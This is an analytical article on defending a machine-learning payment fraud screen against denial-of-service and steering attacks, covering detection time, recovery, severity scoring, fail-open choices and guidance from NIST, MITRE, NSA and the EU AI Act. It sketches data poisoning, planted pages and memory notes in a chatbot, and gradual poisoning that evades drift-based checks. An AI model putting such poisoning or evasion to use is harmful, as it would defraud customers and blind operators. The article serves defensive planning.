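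Attackers don't need direct access to a model. The kinds of access MITRE describes range from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its data are collected. They include using a product that relies on the model, which any customer of the payment company can do.

Finally, the company should estimate how long an error could go unnoticed, because the loss grows with that time. Attacker B gains 18 payments a day, so to keep B's total below 200, the company has to detect the attack within 11 days. The attack takes about three days to show up in overall recall once the labels are in, so the labels would have to arrive within about eight days. If they take 30 days, the company needs either faster labels or a way to recover the money later.

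| | Attacker A, denial of service | Attacker B, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An extortionist, a vandal, or a fraudster who knows that the screen fails open | A fraudster, perhaps with help from an employee |
| Gain | A ransom, disruption or unscreened payments | 18 extra fraudulent payments a day |
| Access | A way to send requests in bulk | Control over payment details, training records or the model's files |
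| Signal | Long queues and late verdicts | More missed frauds, mostly in one merchant category |
| Time to notice | Minutes | 1 to 30 days, depending on the measure, plus the delay before labels arrive |
| Harm | In two hours, about 8,300 payments released unchecked or held up | In 30 days, about 540 extra frauds |
| Response | Block the flood, restore service and check any payments released meanwhile | Limit further losses, date the start, find the affected payments, notify people and restore a trusted version |

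### Ending an outage

After a flood, the company blocks the traffic, restarts anything that crashed and works through the queue. It can tell from its logs when the outage began and ended. If the screen failed open, staff also have to check the payments released during the outage.

Restarting a server works only if the cause of the failure is gone. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a change to a database's permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The change doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. According to ilert, the file went out across the network every five minutes, and servers alternated between good and bad versions. A server restarted during that period could soon have failed again.

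ilert also describes a difference between Cloudflare's newer and older servers. The newer ones returned errors. The older ones kept running but gave visitors a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked traffic by its score turned real people away. One fault had caused both an obvious outage and wrong answers in the correct format. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected a denial-of-service attack, as Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports, but nobody had attacked the network.

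Some denial-of-service attacks leave damage that a restart can't repair. If availability poisoning has ruined a model, its owner needs to restore an older version or retrain it. *Odyssey*, a MITRE report on machine-learning security (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), lists "unreliable execution" as a form of denial of service but puts it under integrity. NIST's taxonomy puts availability poisoning under availability. *Odyssey*'s grouping is more convenient for planning a recovery, because poisoning requires similar repairs whatever the attacker's goal.

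### Looking back after steering

Suppose B poisoned the training data and went undetected for 30 days. In that time, the fraud screen made 3 million decisions and passed 600 of B's fraudulent payments, about 540 of them because of the attack. It also missed 2,940 frauds by other people, so investigators can't identify B's payments just by looking for missed fraud.

The company first has to work out when the attack began. It can look for the day that best divides its records into a period with the usual number of missed frauds and a period with more. If it uses the daily number across all payments, it would pick the exact day about 60% of the time, assuming normally distributed noise and known error rates. If it uses only the affected merchant category, it would almost always be right. A gradual attack would be harder to date because the change has no clear beginning.

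The first bad verdict may also come well after the first bad record. If the company retrains its screen every month, B's records could sit in the training data for weeks before they have any effect. NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, in which each person signs the changes they make. With such a ledger, the company could trace when the bad records arrived and who added them. NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant, but deleting it too soon here would remove the evidence.

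Next, the company has to find the affected payments. If it has kept the details of all 3 million payments, it can run them through a clean model, which takes about 33 hours on one server at 40 milliseconds each. The clean model would hold about 540 of B's 600 payments. If it also held 0.2% of the other payments that the poisoned screen passed, because the two models differ, staff would have to review about 6,400 payments to find the 540. At three minutes each, the review would take about 320 hours.

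The other 60 payments would get past the clean model too. Customers' complaints may reveal some of them, and staff can search for payments that share features with those already found. The search matters even more after evasion, because a clean model would pass the disguised payments again.

The company must then tell customers. Warning everyone whose payment passed right away would cover about 2.9 million payments, of which only one in 4,900 was B's. Waiting for a precise list avoids needless alarm but gives victims less time to dispute a charge. The company could contact the holders of clearly affected cards at once and others as the review proceeds. Customers who lost money to other fraudsters in those 30 days also need help, so separating B's frauds from the rest matters more for measuring the attack than for refunds.

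Finally, the company has to restore a version it can trust. A backup from before the first bad verdict may already be poisoned, so it needs one from before the first bad record. If it keeps backups for only 14 days, it has none that old and must clean the training data and retrain. Cleaning includes correcting the records of any of B's 600 payments that nobody reported, because those records still describe the payments as honest. The company also has to close the route B used to add records, or B can start again.

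Some harm is irreversible. A chatbot's operator can remove a planted page from its search index and, if its logs include the pages the model read, find the conversations that used it, but can't undo a purchase that a user made on the chatbot's advice. The operator also has to delete notes planted in the chatbot's saved memory one account at a time, because restarting the service doesn't remove them.

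### Why downtime underrates steering

Companies use a severity score to decide how urgently to respond to an incident and whom to involve. Many operations teams base it largely on how long a service was down and for how many users. Over 30 days, A's two-hour outage lowers the screen's availability to 99.7%, while B's attack leaves it at 100% and would score zero on a scale that measured only downtime.

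B does more damage than A, although A causes more downtime. If the screen fails open, A's outage lets through about 75 frauds that the screen would have caught, compared with 540 for B. Downtime doesn't measure these missed frauds or the review work that B also requires.

A better score for steering would combine the number of wrong decisions the attack caused, the average loss from each and the cost of finding them. But on the first day, the company may know only that it can't rely on any decision made since the last successful check. That could put 3 million decisions in doubt, of which 540, or 0.018%, later turn out to be wrong because of the attack.

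Scoring the incident as 3 million wrong decisions would greatly overstate its severity if the suspicion turned out to be mistaken, but counting only confirmed frauds would make it look minor until the review was nearly complete. The company could record both numbers and adjust the score as the review brings them closer together. Downtime is still a sensible measure for A's attack if the screen fails closed, because the main harm is then delay to about 8,250 honest payments.

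### Fail open or fail closed

A company that suspects steering can shut the system down at once. This limits the attacker's gains, but it also lets anyone who can raise suspicion cause an outage. Suppose a merchant category normally has four missed frauds a day, and the payment screen shuts down when the count reaches 14. An attacker could reach that limit by having accomplices report ten honest payments as fraudulent, which is much easier than poisoning a model.

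If the system fails open, payments keep moving when the fraud screen stops, so false suspicion does less harm to honest customers, but a fraudster can use an outage to get payments through unchecked. Failing closed for two hours stops about 83 frauds and delays 8,250 honest payments, so it is the better choice only if the average fraud does more harm than delaying 99 honest payments. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent instead of one in 100, that number would be 999.

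Both failures seem to have occurred in one incident in August 2025. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud reports* (2025) cites a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report that PayPal's scam filter was entirely or largely disrupted. German banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits and stopped PayPal payments. Merchants then had to wait for their money, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*.

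PayPal's own screening had apparently failed open, letting payments through unchecked, and the banks responded by blocking them. The newspaper put the blocked payments at more than €10 billion without naming its sources. A banking source told Reuters the total was between hundreds of millions and billions, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. PayPal confirmed only a temporary service interruption. The reports describe a malfunction rather than an attack, but they show that one company's choice to fail open can force another to block payments.

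The table compares options between the two extremes during B's attack. It assumes a simpler fallback model that catches 70% of all frauds, including B's, holds 2% of honest payments, and makes errors independently of the main screen. It also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the suspect merchant category receives 2,000 payments a day, including all of B's.

| What the company does while it investigates | Frauds passed per day | Honest payments held per day | Payments to review per day |
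|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps using the poisoned screen | 118 | 990 | 1,872 |
| Switches it off and releases everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches it off and reviews everything | 0 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Uses only the fallback model | 300 | 1,980 | 2,680 |
| Holds any payment that either model flags | 35 | 2,950 | 3,915 |
| Holds the suspect category and screens the rest | 96 | 2,930 | 3,834 |

Reviewing every payment by hand is impractical. At three minutes each, it would take 5,000 hours of work a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. The company could manually review only a small share of payments, such as the largest ones.

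Replacing the poisoned screen with the fallback model would let through more fraud than B's attack does, because B corrupts only a few verdicts and the fallback is worse at all the others. Running both models works much better, but it holds three times as many honest payments, and the company has to be sure that the fallback wasn't trained on the same poisoned records. A fallback on its own is more useful against A. During a two-hour outage, it would let through about 25 frauds instead of 83, provided the flood didn't overwhelm it too.

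Partial shutdown stops all of B's payments and affects 2% of the traffic. But it depends on choosing the right category, and an attacker could raise false suspicion about a competitor's category to have it held. The company could reduce this risk by requiring evidence from a second source before extending a shutdown, and by ending the shutdown at a set time unless someone renews it.

These comparisons also assume that B's attack stays the same size. If the company doesn't know how much control B has, it can't rule out that the poisoned screen will start passing all 1,000 frauds tomorrow. This is a good reason to add the fallback model immediately, even before anyone has confirmed the attack.

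### Voluntary guidance

Much of the official guidance on attacks against AI is voluntary. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sets no legal requirements. It also doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk because, they say, that depends on the use. The taxonomy treats availability and integrity as separate top-level categories. For predictive AI, it lists evasion and targeted poisoning only under integrity, and attacks on energy use and response time only under availability.

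The two goals share some methods. For generative AI, data poisoning has the same reference code, NISTAML.013, under both goals, and each kind of prompt injection also has one code for both. An incident log that contains only the method's code doesn't show what the attacker wanted, so the company would need to record the goal as well.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which places no duties on operators, puts both goals under one tactic, Impact, but separates some of the techniques within it. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) announced monthly updates and a filter that distinguishes emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter could help a company with limited time decide which attacks to plan for, although a mature technique may not threaten that company's system.

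OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for language-model applications. Standard Intelligence's *AI specific threats* summarises what appears to be an earlier edition, which has separate entries for training data poisoning and model denial of service. These entries separate the usual cases of steering outputs and denying service, but poisoning could serve either goal, as could prompt injection, which has its own entry.

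The joint guidance on data security is voluntary too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) that operators of critical infrastructure and other organisations are "encouraged" to review the guidance. The guidance is mainly about data integrity and describes attempts to deceive, manipulate or disrupt AI systems as one group of threats.

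Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database. This partial shutdown is useful because someone who caused the check to fail could delay the next version of the model, but the current version would keep running.

NSA's advice on telling drift from poisoning is riskier. The agency considers gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This may often be right, since ordinary drift is common, but an attacker who expects defenders to follow the rule can make changes slowly, as in the poisoning experiments on network and industrial detectors. The guidance also recommends regular retraining on current data to deal with drift, which could train the model on more of the attacker's examples. A company should therefore check where the new data came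 from before retraining, however gradual the change was.

The guidance mentions planning for incidents, but it doesn't explain how to determine when a steering attack began, trace past decisions or notify the people affected.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act imposes legal duties, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as when the payment screen learns from frauds it wrongly passed.

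Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attackers' attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", which is broad enough to include steering and at least some denial of service. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but not denial of service. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the listed attacks.

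The article therefore covers steering more explicitly than outages, but it doesn't divide attacks by goal. Its distinction between faults and attacks can also be hard to apply during an incident. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both hostile and innocent causes can change a model's outputs, through the model, its inputs or its training data. The Cloudflare outage shows that even experienced staff may at first misjudge the cause.

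The Act doesn't specify whether a system should fail open or fail closed. An explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies appear. For a payment screen, interruption could mean releasing or holding every payment, and the company would have to work out which was safer. Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* also points out that the Act does little to explain the attacks it names.

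These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the date before the postponement as 2 August 2026. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

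Article 15 may not apply to the model that screens payments. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, an account of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system intended mainly to detect fraud would not count as high-risk. If the company also used a model to decide who gets credit, that model would probably count as high-risk. The same poisoned records could then corrupt both models, but Article 15 would cover only the credit model.
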